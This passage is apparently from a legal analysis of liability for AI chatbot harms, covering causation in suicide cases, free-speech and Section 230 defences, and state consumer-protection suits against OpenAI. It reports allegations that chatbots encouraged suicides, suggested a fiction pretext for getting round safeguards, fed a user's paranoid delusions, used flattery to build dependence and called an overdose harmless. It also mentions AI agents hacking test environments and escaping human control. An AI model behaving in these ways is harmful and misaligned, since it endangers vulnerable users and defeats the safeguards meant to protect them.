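A substantial factor has to be more than trivial, but it needn't be the only cause. Conduct usually isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so the newer test still includes the but-for test. The exception is for causes that were each sufficient alone, such as two fires that merge and burn down a house.

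*Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992) makes causation hard to prove for plaintiffs who sue over an assistant's silence. A California appeal court rejected a claim over the death of a woman whose doctor had failed to diagnose her cancer, because she would probably have died even with proper care. Suppose that a good reply would lead 30 in 100 people in the spreadsheet man's position to call an ambulance. If the assistant ignores his overdose, as in version A, he loses under *Bromme*, because he would probably not have called even after a good reply. If the figure were 60 in 100, he could recover in full. Under the Hand formula, it can be careless to omit a precaution that helps only a few people, but each plaintiff still has to show that it would probably have helped him.

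### When a suicide breaks the chain

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger injured in a train collision killed himself eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that the railway had not legally caused his death, reasoning that he had chosen to die.

That rule has exceptions. Hospitals and jails can be liable for failing to protect people in their custody, as the court in *Nally* accepted. *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal decision about a man who killed himself after alleged harassment, added two more. A defendant who meant to cause serious distress can be liable if the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. A defendant who was only careless can be liable if the carelessness caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to die. The careless defendant is not liable if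 the person could still control the act, because the suicide then breaks the chain of causation.

Some courts have since moved away from that last requirement. In *Kivland v. Columbia Orthopaedic Group* (2011), a man killed himself after spinal surgery left him paralysed and in severe pain. Missouri's highest court held that his family did not have to prove he was insane. Expert evidence that the injury led to the suicide could be enough.

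The uncontrollable-impulse test suits the case of a user whom an assistant allegedly drove into psychosis. It suits the case of Adam Raine's family less well, because their complaint describes months of planning, which suggests some control. Their better argument is that suicide was the danger the safeguards existed to prevent. Under § 449 of the Second Restatement, a later act does not relieve a defendant of liability if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. This argument works only if OpenAI owed Adam a duty, so *Nally* remains an obstacle to claims that the assistant did too little.

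The same principle applies to a gunman's crime, which is a superseding cause if the provider could not have foreseen it, but not if the provider helped him plan an attack after clear signs of what he intended.

In the suit over Bowen Wan's epilepsy drug, nobody alleges that she meant to die, so the old suicide rule is irrelevant. The dispute will be medical, over whether the dose cuts caused her death.

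### What chat logs can and cannot prove

Around 4 a.m. on the day he died, Zane Shamblin told ChatGPT that it was time to end his life. According to the complaint quoted in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, ChatGPT's reply included the words "rest easy" and "you did good". A jury would not need an expert to see that as encouragement. But no one can tell from the log whether he would have lived if ChatGPT had urged him to call someone, since he had apparently decided before he wrote.

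Evidence from outside the chat can help fill that gap. Mathias Habib's father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. One of the boy's paintings has the line "The flourishing mind suffers in the presence of MAN" on the back. This suggests that the conversations affected his thinking offline. It doesn't prove that they caused his death, and a teenager who was already unhappy might have been drawn to such ideas anyway.

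It is generally hard to infer causation from chat logs. People who already feel suicidal are more likely to start conversations about suicide, so a long record of these conversations could be a symptom, a cause or both. Users also exaggerate, test the software and write fiction. The logs leave out arguments at home, changes in medication and anything the person read elsewhere. Lawyers will probably call psychologists to reconstruct the person's state of mind from interviews and medical records, and the two sides' experts will disagree.

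The number of times an assistant mentioned suicide is ambiguous evidence, because a message that refers someone to a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. The Raine complaint alleges that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, but that total mixes harmful replies with helpful ones. The order of events is more useful evidence. A family has a stronger case if the assistant raised the subject first, or if it talked the user out of a plan to tell a relative.

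### OpenAI's answer to the Raine family

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI blames Adam's death at least partly on his "misuse" of ChatGPT. The terms of use required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, prohibited bypassing the service's safeguards or using it for self-harm, and warned users not to rely on its output as their only source of truth. OpenAI also says that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and was taking a medicine that can make such thoughts worse. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, adds that the company's defence also relies on ChatGPT's refusals and its referrals to help.

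*Breach of the terms.* In California, misuse is a complete defence to strict product liability only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it and it should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. OpenAI will struggle to argue that a distressed teenager's talk of suicide was unforeseeable when its own terms prohibit self-harm. It also cannot rely much on the terms as a contract, because California lets minors cancel most contracts and the state's Supreme Court held in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964) that a seller's contractual disclaimer does not defeat strict liability.

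The argument about bypassing safeguards is better. Reason quotes the legal scholar Jess Miers, who says it is hard to justify liability when a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them. But it takes no technical skill to say that a request is research for a story, and the Raines allege that ChatGPT itself suggested this explanation to Adam. If so, it would be perverse to blame him for using it. The case against the company would be much weaker if a user had spent days building an elaborate workaround.

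A victim's history of depression does not excuse a company that made it fatal, because under the thin-skull rule a defendant has to take the victim as it finds him. The history still matters to factual causation, because OpenAI can argue that Adam would have died even without ChatGPT. It may also reduce damages if it had already shortened his life expectancy.

*Referrals to help.* ChatGPT's referrals are strong evidence against any claim that it should have mentioned a crisis line, because one more would probably have changed nothing. They are weaker evidence against the claim that ChatGPT encouraged him. A doctor who tells a patient on Monday to go to hospital is still responsible for telling him on Tuesday that he can stay at home. Google also points to referrals in the case of Jonathan Gavalas, whose father alleges that Gemini coached him to suicide. The company says Gemini referred him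 to a hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. A jury would need to know what Gemini wrote between those referrals.

### Sharing the blame

A foreseeable misuse that doesn't defeat the claim can still reduce the damages under *comparative fault*, in which the jury assigns each party a percentage of the blame. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), a driver died when he was thrown from his car in a crash. The defence had evidence that he was drunk and not wearing his seat belt. The California Supreme Court held that comparative fault applies to strict product liability as well as negligence.

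Suppose the man with the spreadsheet believes the assistant's assurance that his overdose is harmless, and a jury values his injury at $1 million. If the jury finds him 40 per cent to blame for not checking, he gets $600,000. In California he would still get $100,000 if he were 90 per cent to blame. Under a 2023 Florida law, plaintiffs in most negligence cases recover nothing if they are more than half to blame.

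Blaming a suicidal person for the suicide is more awkward. New Jersey's highest court refused to allow it in *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), where a patient jumped from a hospital window after taking an overdose. The court reasoned that the staff had a duty to protect her from harming herself, so she could not be at fault for the act they should have prevented. That reasoning would apply to an assistant only if a court first found a duty to protect its users from suicide. Children are also judged by what is reasonable for someone of their age and experience, which would reduce Adam Raine's share of the blame.

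When a user kills someone else, the victim is usually blameless but the killer takes much of the blame. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a man attacked in a bar's car park sued the bar. The jury put 75 per cent of the fault on the attacker, 20 per cent on the bar and 5 per cent on the victim. California makes each defendant pay only its own share of damages for pain, grief and similar losses, so the bar owed 20 per cent of them. A provider found careless in a shooting case could use the same rule to avoid paying most of the damages for such losses.

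### California's AB 316

A provider might also argue that the assistant acted independently, since the model produced the words and nobody at the company chose them. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it autonomously caused the harm a plaintiff alleges.

The law bars a provider from arguing that "the model decided to call the overdose harmless, so we are not responsible", but it expressly leaves defendants free to dispute causation and foreseeability and to blame other people. A provider can still argue, for example, that it tested the model carefully and had no reason to expect such an answer. In a negligence case, the barred argument and the permitted one may rest on the same evidence. The law also doesn't create a duty of care or make bad output a breach.

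California's statute barring the defence that an AI acted autonomously may not apply to the earlier deaths, because the state's courts presume that new statutes are not retroactive. That probably makes little difference, since no court seems to have accepted the defence. It would also have a poor chance under existing law, because a company that sells a machine is responsible for the machine's design and testing.

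### What *Garcia* decided about speech

The First Amendment limits damages awards as well as statutes, because a large award can suppress speech as effectively as a ban. Character Technologies therefore asked Judge Conway to dismiss Megan Garcia's suit, arguing that it would penalize protected speech.

The judge held that the company could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, as the Free Speech Center reports. But she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech, partly because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model qualify.

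Conway declined to decide in the company's favour, before seeing evidence, that chatbot output is speech. The company could have raised the defence again at summary judgment, but the case settled before it did. She also did not consider how much protection the output would get if it were speech. People often describe her decision as a ruling that chatbot output is not speech, which goes further than she did. Garcia's own lawyers described it that way in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), which states that "the outputs are not protected speech".

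### The case for protecting the output

Goldman (2025), a law professor, calls the judge's reasoning clearly wrong in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. Goldman argues that words strung together are the definition of speech, and that the uncertain question is who the speaker is. In Goldman's view, the defendants confused matters by relying on listeners' rights without claiming to be speakers themselves. Companies have free-speech rights, so the defendants could have argued that Character Technologies was publishing through its chatbot.

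Character Technologies had argued that listeners may receive speech "regardless of its source", according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The best precedent for this argument is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The court relied on the recipients' rights and did not need to decide whether foreign governments had any. Similarly, a chatbot's lack of rights need not affect its users' rights.

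Garcia replied that listeners' rights derive from a human speaker, and that none of the defendants claimed the words as their own. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports that she described the output as "probabilistic computations". This argument is the weaker half of her case, particularly for general-purpose assistants. Someone who asks ChatGPT about abortion law or a war wants information, and a government ban on the answers would plainly be censorship. It would be strange if the First Amendment did not apply to such a ban because software wrote the sentences.

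### The incitement test

If the output is speech, providers will argue that plaintiffs must satisfy the strict test for incitement. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state can punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if it is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Calvert thinks this would defeat most injury claims against chatbot companies, including those for negligence. A company that was merely careless can hardly have directed its speech at producing a result.

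Courthouse News reports that Character Technologies cited a suit over Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution". In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeal court ruled against the parents of a 19-year-old who shot himself after listening to Osbourne's records, finding no incitement in the lyrics.

But the best answer to the comparison is in *McCollum* itself, where the judges distinguished *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). In *Weirum*, a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find its travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing after him forced a motorist off the road, and the motorist died. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station without applying the incitement test, because the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act". The *McCollum* judges considered a record made years earlier different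 from a station urging listeners on in real time. An assistant replying to one person about that person's plans is much closer to the radio station.

Courts in criminal cases also distinguish encouragement from practical help. William Melchert-Dinkel posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged people to kill themselves. In his case, Minnesota's highest court in 2014 struck down a state law's bans on advising or encouraging suicide, but upheld its ban on assisting suicide, which can cover instructions given in words. On that reasoning, a claim that ChatGPT supplied information about methods is less vulnerable to a free-speech defence than a claim that it romanticised death. False medical reassurance is also a poor fit for the incitement test, because it doesn't advocate anything.

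### Does attacking the design avoid the problem?

Plaintiffs prefer to say they are suing over the assistant's design rather than its words. Conway made the same distinction in the product ruling. In 2023 the judge overseeing California's social media cases held that the First Amendment did not bar negligence claims over how platforms operate.

Goldman calls the distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and because design is part of a company's expression. The first objection has some merit for assistants, because their design is hard to separate from their answers. The second goes too far, because an automatic alert to a trusted contact expresses no opinion, and a rule against giving method information to someone who has just announced a suicide plan leaves the company free to publish almost anything else. Courts will probably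 protect assistants' output from censorship in general while allowing claims over specific, dangerous exchanges with a known user.

No court seems to have decided since *Garcia* whether an assistant's output is protected speech. The question is in dispute in the Florida State University case. Law360 reports that the widow told the court in October 2026 that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct. National Law Review lists the protected-speech question among the issues that the coordinated California cases will have to address.

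### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, is the reason people rarely win suits against websites over what other users post. Under it, an online service cannot be treated as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". That term covers anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

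The Ninth Circuit's test for the immunity has three requirements. The defendant must run an interactive computer service, the claim must treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information must come from someone else. ChatGPT probably counts as such a service. The defence looks weakest on the third requirement, because OpenAI's own system composes the replies.

Lawfare illustrates the difference with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. If a user posts a war video, X can claim immunity for hosting it because the video comes from a third party. If another user asks Grok whether the video is real and Grok answers, X itself has supplied new information. Justice Gorsuch similarly suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated poetry or polemics would go beyond what the law protects.

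Providers can reply that a model learns from text other people wrote and writes in response to the user's prompt. Reason quotes Goldman's suggestion that courts might treat the user and the model as co-creators, a status with no clear precedent. Immunity is most plausible when an assistant quotes a web page accurately and someone sues over the page. It is much less plausible for the spreadsheet conversation, because the man said he had taken tablets but only the assistant claimed they were harmless.

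A plaintiff may also show that the second requirement is not met. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two boys sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive at more than 100 miles an hour. The Ninth Circuit held that they were suing Snap as a product designer, not as a publisher. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts denied Meta immunity in a suit over Instagram's allegedly addictive features, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026).

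### Has a court applied Section 230 to an assistant?

No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers an AI assistant's own replies in an injury case. Goldman's account of the *Garcia* ruling reports no decision on the question. OpenAI did not raise the defence in *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that the company saw no reason to risk a bad precedent when it could win on ordinary defamation law. OpenAI won in May 2025. According to Quinn Emanuel, the Georgia court held that, given ChatGPT's warnings, no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact. The journalist who read the false claim had not believed it, so the case is a poor guide to cases in which users do believe what they read.

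The closest rulings concern uses of AI other than assistants. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), where a federal court in California held that X did not lose its immunity by using AI to moderate posts. In *Bouck v. Meta*, in March 2026, the same court refused immunity because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of advertisements. Goldman (2026) reports in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the plaintiffs later lost anyway, because federal securities law overrode their claims. *Bouck* weakens the case for immunity for assistants, which write far more of the final text than an advertising tool does.

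In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit (2026) held that Meta could not immediately appeal a refusal of Section 230 immunity. A provider in the same position would normally have to wait for a final judgment before appealing, which makes losing the immunity argument more expensive and settlement more attractive.

### Two suits over the Soelberg and Adams deaths

All these defences could matter in the litigation over Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker. In August 2025 he killed his mother, 83-year-old Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. Their estates allege that ChatGPT fed his paranoid delusions for months. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, ChatGPT allegedly told him that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him.

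Adams' estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in San Francisco Superior Court that December (Fortune, 2025), and the case is now one of the coordinated California cases. Soelberg's estate filed *Lyons v. OpenAI* in federal court about three weeks later. In March 2026 OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal suit under the *Colorado River* doctrine, which lets a federal court give way to a parallel state case in exceptional circumstances.

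Seeborg refused on 13 April. He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one, and accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his main reason, that whether ChatGPT caused Adams' death by encouraging delusions is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused Soelberg's suicide that way. He decided only that both cases could proceed at once, and did not rule on whether ChatGPT is a product, whether its output is protected speech, whether Section 230 applies or whether OpenAI is liable.

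Seeborg's distinction matters for the defences too. Adams took no part in the conversations at issue and did nothing wrong, so OpenAI can't reduce her estate's claim by blaming her. It will blame her son and argue that his crime was a superseding cause. His estate has to overcome the suicide rule, his history of alcohol abuse and the fact that he had just killed his mother, though an uncontrollable delusion would help its case under *Tate*. The two estates may also need different evidence of what OpenAI knew, because knowing that a chatbot can worsen suicidal thoughts is different from knowing that it can make a user violent.

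No court seems to have ruled on the substance of either suit by early December 2026. In June, Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* still listed the April order as the latest development. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the state cases could last for years.

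## Applying consumer protection law

Consumer protection laws ban businesses from deceiving consumers or treating them unfairly. A state that sues a provider under these laws doesn't have to prove that the assistant killed or injured anyone, which removes much of the dispute over causation. Iowa's statute, for example, applies "whether or not a person has in fact been misled, deceived, or damaged". A state that wins usually gets civil penalties and a court order against the practice, which do little for a bereaved family.

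The penalties can be large. California sued Johnson & Johnson over marketing that hid the risks of its pelvic mesh implants, and did not have to identify any patient the marketing had misled. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication.

Deception claims also avoid two of the providers' main defences, because they concern the company's own advertising rather than the assistant's replies. The US Supreme Court held in *Central Hudson* (1980) that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, and Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided.

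### The federal tests

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can enforce it.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim, omission or practice is *deceptive* if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is *material*, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC considers the overall impression, and good intentions are no defence. A company also needs evidence for a factual claim before making it. The FTC accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its software worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled for $193,000.

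Congress defined unfairness in 1994. A practice is *unfair* only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- The benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC has weaker remedies than most states. It can order a company to stop, but it usually cannot fine anyone for a first violation of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its main way of getting refunds for consumers.

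### How state statutes differ

Every state has its own consumer protection statute, and many copy Section 5. Florida's legislature told courts to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations. Kansas bans "unconscionable" practices where Section 5 bans unfair ones. Some states have several overlapping statutes. Nebraska, for example, is suing OpenAI under its Consumer Protection Act, its Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a new code on online design for children, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026).

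Penalties also vary. Arizona's maximum is $10,000 for each wilful violation. Iowa's is $40,000, but under its statute a company does not commit separate violations merely by repeating the same conduct to more people. That rule matters far more than the maximum for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

### The eight suits of October 2026

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The states share outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe, trustworthy and reliable when it was none of these.

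The states challenge OpenAI's assurances to parents and the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that it claimed for its app. They also say OpenAI broke a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. The pledge is the easiest of these statements to test, because computing power can be measured. A claim that ChatGPT is "safe" is much harder to test, and a court might consider it *puffery*, which is praise too vague for any reasonable buyer to rely on. Courts do not treat puffery as deceptive. But the pledge has the least to do with users in danger, because few of them chose ChatGPT for OpenAI's research budget.

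The evidence so far consists mostly of chat logs, whistleblowers' accounts and OpenAI's own admissions, which *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) describes as a shared and limited set. Iowa's petition also cites private suits by parents, including one over a son's fatal mixture of drugs, according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026). Another plaintiff's allegations prove nothing by themselves, so the states will need OpenAI's internal documents. New York and California may get some first. *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* (ConsumerAffairs) reports that the two states lead a separate investigation and that New York has issued a subpoena covering advertising, health data and OpenAI's internal rules for its models.

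Arizona's suit relies entirely on consumer protection law, and Zweifel-Keegan uses its counts as a guide to the others:

| What Arizona alleges | Theory | Does it need a false statement? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI misdescribed ChatGPT's safety, its suitability for teenagers, human oversight and its app-store age ratings | Deception | Yes |
| OpenAI hid its use of flattery and human-like behaviour to make users dependent | Deception by omission | No, but OpenAI must have hidden something material |
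| OpenAI designed a dangerous, addictive product without adequate age checks or testing | Unfairness | No |
| ChatGPT gives unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice | Unfairness | No |
| OpenAI failed to secure its test environments and hid the hacking by AI agents that resulted | Deception | No, but OpenAI must have hidden something material |

The two unfairness counts fit emergencies best. In version B of the spreadsheet conversation, the assistant gives inaccurate medical advice by calling the man's overdose harmless. In version A, it ignores the overdose, which a state could present as a result of inadequate testing. Neither argument depends on what the provider promised.

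Some of the other states go beyond consumer protection law. Arkansas adds claims of negligence, public nuisance and defective design, which again raise the questions of duty and of whether ChatGPT is a product. Arkansas and Montana also sue under laws protecting minors' data, and Iowa emphasises harm to older residents, which can increase the penalties.

Zweifel-Keegan reports that the states want civil penalties, data deletion, and injunctions that could halt OpenAI's tests of advanced AI until it adds specific safeguards. An injunction could matter most to users in danger, because a judge could order OpenAI to build a particular crisis response for everyone in the state. But the states filed separately to reach local juries, and their courts could issue conflicting orders. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas added another suit on 23 October.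 No court appears to have ruled on the substance of any of these cases by early December.

### Florida's suit

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June. According to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's page for parents, which described ChatGPT as "built with safety in mind". The complaint's first numbered paragraph, which consists only of the words "Not so", rejects that description.

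Much of the complaint concerns advertisements unrelated to safety. They show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, pricing products for a family tamale business and writing self-care plans. Florida also cites company posts about managing healthcare and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state alleges that the advertisements never disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

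This part of the complaint is the most useful for cases about general-purpose assistants. A company that advertises expert help with everything, including health, has arguably claimed to offer expert help with the overdose question too, even though it never mentioned overdoses. Florida's evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable is less convincing, because it relies partly on a study of AI assistants' answers about the news. About 45 per cent of those answers contained errors, but this is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles a medical emergency.

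Florida's consumer statute does not apply to claims for personal injury or death. The state should still be able to seek penalties for misleading advertisements, but OpenAI can object if the state seeks money for the deaths themselves. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that Florida also pleads negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The statute's limit may be one reason for these additional claims. EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* lists, among the state's requests, a judgment that OpenAI breached its duty of care to Florida consumers. To win that judgment, Florida would have to overcome the no-rescue rule like any other plaintiff, at least where ChatGPT merely failed to help.

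The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 users, OpenAI could owe $1 billion, and Florida alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. The violations must be wilful, which in Florida means only that the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. OpenAI had some notice, because in December 2025 42 attorneys general wrote to it and other AI companies to demand better safeguards for chatbots, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *West Virginia Sends Letter to A.I. Software Companies Demanding Safeguards*.

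### When the provider promised nothing

Suppose the provider in the spreadsheet conversation had advertised help with office work and said nothing about health or safety. The FTC considered a similar silence in *International Harvester* (1984). Hot fuel could spurt from the company's tractors when a farmer opened the tank, and had badly burned several people. The FTC decided that failing to mention the danger was not deceptive, because the company had made no misleading claim and accidents were so rare that farmers were right to think the tractors reasonably safe. But it found the silence unfair, because the injuries were grave, farmers could not avoid a danger they didn't know about, and an effective warning would have cost little.

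On that reasoning, a state would probably lose a deception claim and have to rely on unfairness. Version B meets the unfairness test fairly easily because the injury is serious, the false reassurance gave the man a reason not to avoid it, and nobody benefits from hearing that a dangerous overdose is harmless.

Version A is a harder case. The provider can argue that the tablets caused the injury and that the man could have avoided it by telephoning for help. The argument about cause is weaker under consumer protection law than in negligence. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), hackers stole the payment details of more than 619,000 hotel customers, and the hotel company argued that it was itself a victim. A federal appeals court held that a company's conduct can be unfair to its customers even when criminals do the direct damage, if the damage was foreseeable. But Wyndham had exposed its customers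 to the theft by storing their details badly, whereas an assistant that ignores an overdose has not exposed anyone to the tablets.

A state has one large advantage over the man himself, because it sues over the practice as a whole. Under *Bromme*, he loses if a good reply would probably not have made him call an ambulance. But if a better assistant would have got 30 of every 100 such users to hospital, the state can argue that the practice causes substantial injury without showing which 30 they are.

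Most providers have promised something, though. A parent who reads that ChatGPT is "built with safety in mind" could reasonably expect it to respond well when a child mentions suicide. An adult who wants a formula corrected would probably not take the phrase as a promise about overdoses. OpenAI can also argue that the phrase describes an intention, which may have been sincere.

General claims become riskier when somebody can check them. Uber advertised its background checks on drivers as "industry-leading". The district attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles sued, pointing out that Uber did not take fingerprints, and in 2016 the company agreed to pay at least $10 million. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI answered the October suits by saying it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", a claim that anyone with access to rival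 assistants could test.

### The FTC's chatbot inquiry

In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into how AI chatbots affect children. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* cites the inquiry as a sign of federal enforcement to come. The FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. It used its power to study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law. OpenAI's inclusion suggests that the FTC cared more about how children use a chatbot than about the purpose its maker sells it for.

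The FTC does not appear to have published any findings from that study. Zweifel-Keegan, citing Axios, writes that the agency sent investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026, the day the eight states sued. Each was more than 50 pages long and requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Such a demand is a more serious step than the 2025 study because it works like a subpoena and is part of a law enforcement investigation. The investigation may still end without a case, and the request for documents on security incidents suggests that the FTC is looking into more than crisis response.

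### Private claims under California's Unfair Competition Law

Private plaintiffs cannot sue under Section 5, but California's Unfair Competition Law lets them challenge any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. California's courts disagree about the test for unfairness to consumers, and some have borrowed the FTC's. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. The Raines, for example, accuse OpenAI of breaking the laws against assisting a suicide and practising psychology without a licence.

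Since 2004, a private plaintiff has also had to show that he lost money or property because of the practice. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that people who bought locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A." met this requirement, because they had paid for something they would not otherwise have bought. Someone who subscribed to ChatGPT because of a false safety claim could argue the same. A user of the free version could not make this argument, even if the assistant's advice seriously harmed him, because he paid nothing.

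The law also provides no damages, but a court can order refunds and issue an injunction. A family whose child died might recover a few months of subscription fees, so for most families the injunction is the only worthwhile remedy.

Charities may be better placed to seek an injunction. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court allowed an organisation to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law if it had spent its own resources countering a practice that threatened its mission. Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued five AI companies under the same law in November 2026, asking only for an injunction. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* concerns AI agents that escape human control, but a suicide prevention charity could try the same approach. It would have to show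 that it had spent staff time or money on the problem itself, not just on preparing to sue.

### The European rule on omissions

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is stricter about omissions than American deception law. A business breaks it by leaving out information that the average consumer needs for an informed *transactional decision*, such as whether to buy or keep a product, if the omission is likely to change that decision. When a practice foreseeably affects people who are especially vulnerable because of their age or mental infirmity, courts consider how an average member of that group would react. A provider that knows its safeguards weaken in long conversations might therefore have to tell its customers. But the directive protects only economic choices, which don't include whether to call an ambulance. The man with the spreadsheet would have to argue that he would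 not have chosen the assistant if he had known how it handled emergencies.

### Does this law reward silence?

The state suits could lead a provider's lawyer to advise saying less about safety in public, since an attorney general can call any such statement false. Admitting problems is also risky. Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight states use OpenAI's own admissions about its AI agents against it. A company that published no safety goals, test results or incident reports would have given the states much less evidence to use, but its users would also know less about the product.

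A company that says nothing about safety can still face an unfairness claim, as International Harvester did, or liability for failure to warn. Silence also makes products harder to sell. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 with stronger safeguards and parental controls, and it could hardly sell that to parents without mentioning safety. The law of deception does not punish every statement about safety. If a company said that its assistant usually gives suicidal users a crisis number but can miss warning signs in long conversations, and its tests supported this, a state would have little basis for a deception claim.

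The objection is therefore weak for slogans, since losing them would do users little harm. It is stronger for test results and incident reports, which outsiders need to judge whether an assistant is safe. Attorneys general could reduce that problem by basing deception counts on advertisements and using candid reports only to show what the company knew. Even then, a company would have some reason to keep quiet until a court upholds an unfairness claim over how an assistant treats users in danger.

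## Checking which statutes already require a crisis response

Some states no longer rely only on general rules about negligence or unfairness. They have enacted statutes on what a chatbot must do when a user talks about suicide. A lawyer can read any of them in four steps:

1. Which systems does it cover?
2. What does a user have to say to trigger the obligation?
3. What must the provider then do?
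4. Who can enforce it, and what can they win?

The spreadsheet conversation is a hard test of the first two steps because the man is using an assistant for office work and doesn't say whether he meant to take the overdose.

### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, regulates "companion chatbots". Its definition could include general-purpose assistants, because it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what the provider intends or advertises. SB 243 covers AI that adapts its replies to the user, sounds human and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". One sign of that capability is that the system can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

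ChatGPT probably meets that definition, since it remembers earlier conversations and some users have confided in it for months. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims concludes that a chatbot's purpose doesn't determine whether it is covered unless an exemption applies. FPF's *The Rest of the West*, a comparison by a privacy think tank, lists general-purpose chatbots among the tools that could be covered, and CalMatters (2025) described the bill as applying to ChatGPT. A provider can reply that the legislature chose the word "companion" deliberately, and that almost any fluent chatbot would qualify if capability were enough. No court seems to have ruled on this.

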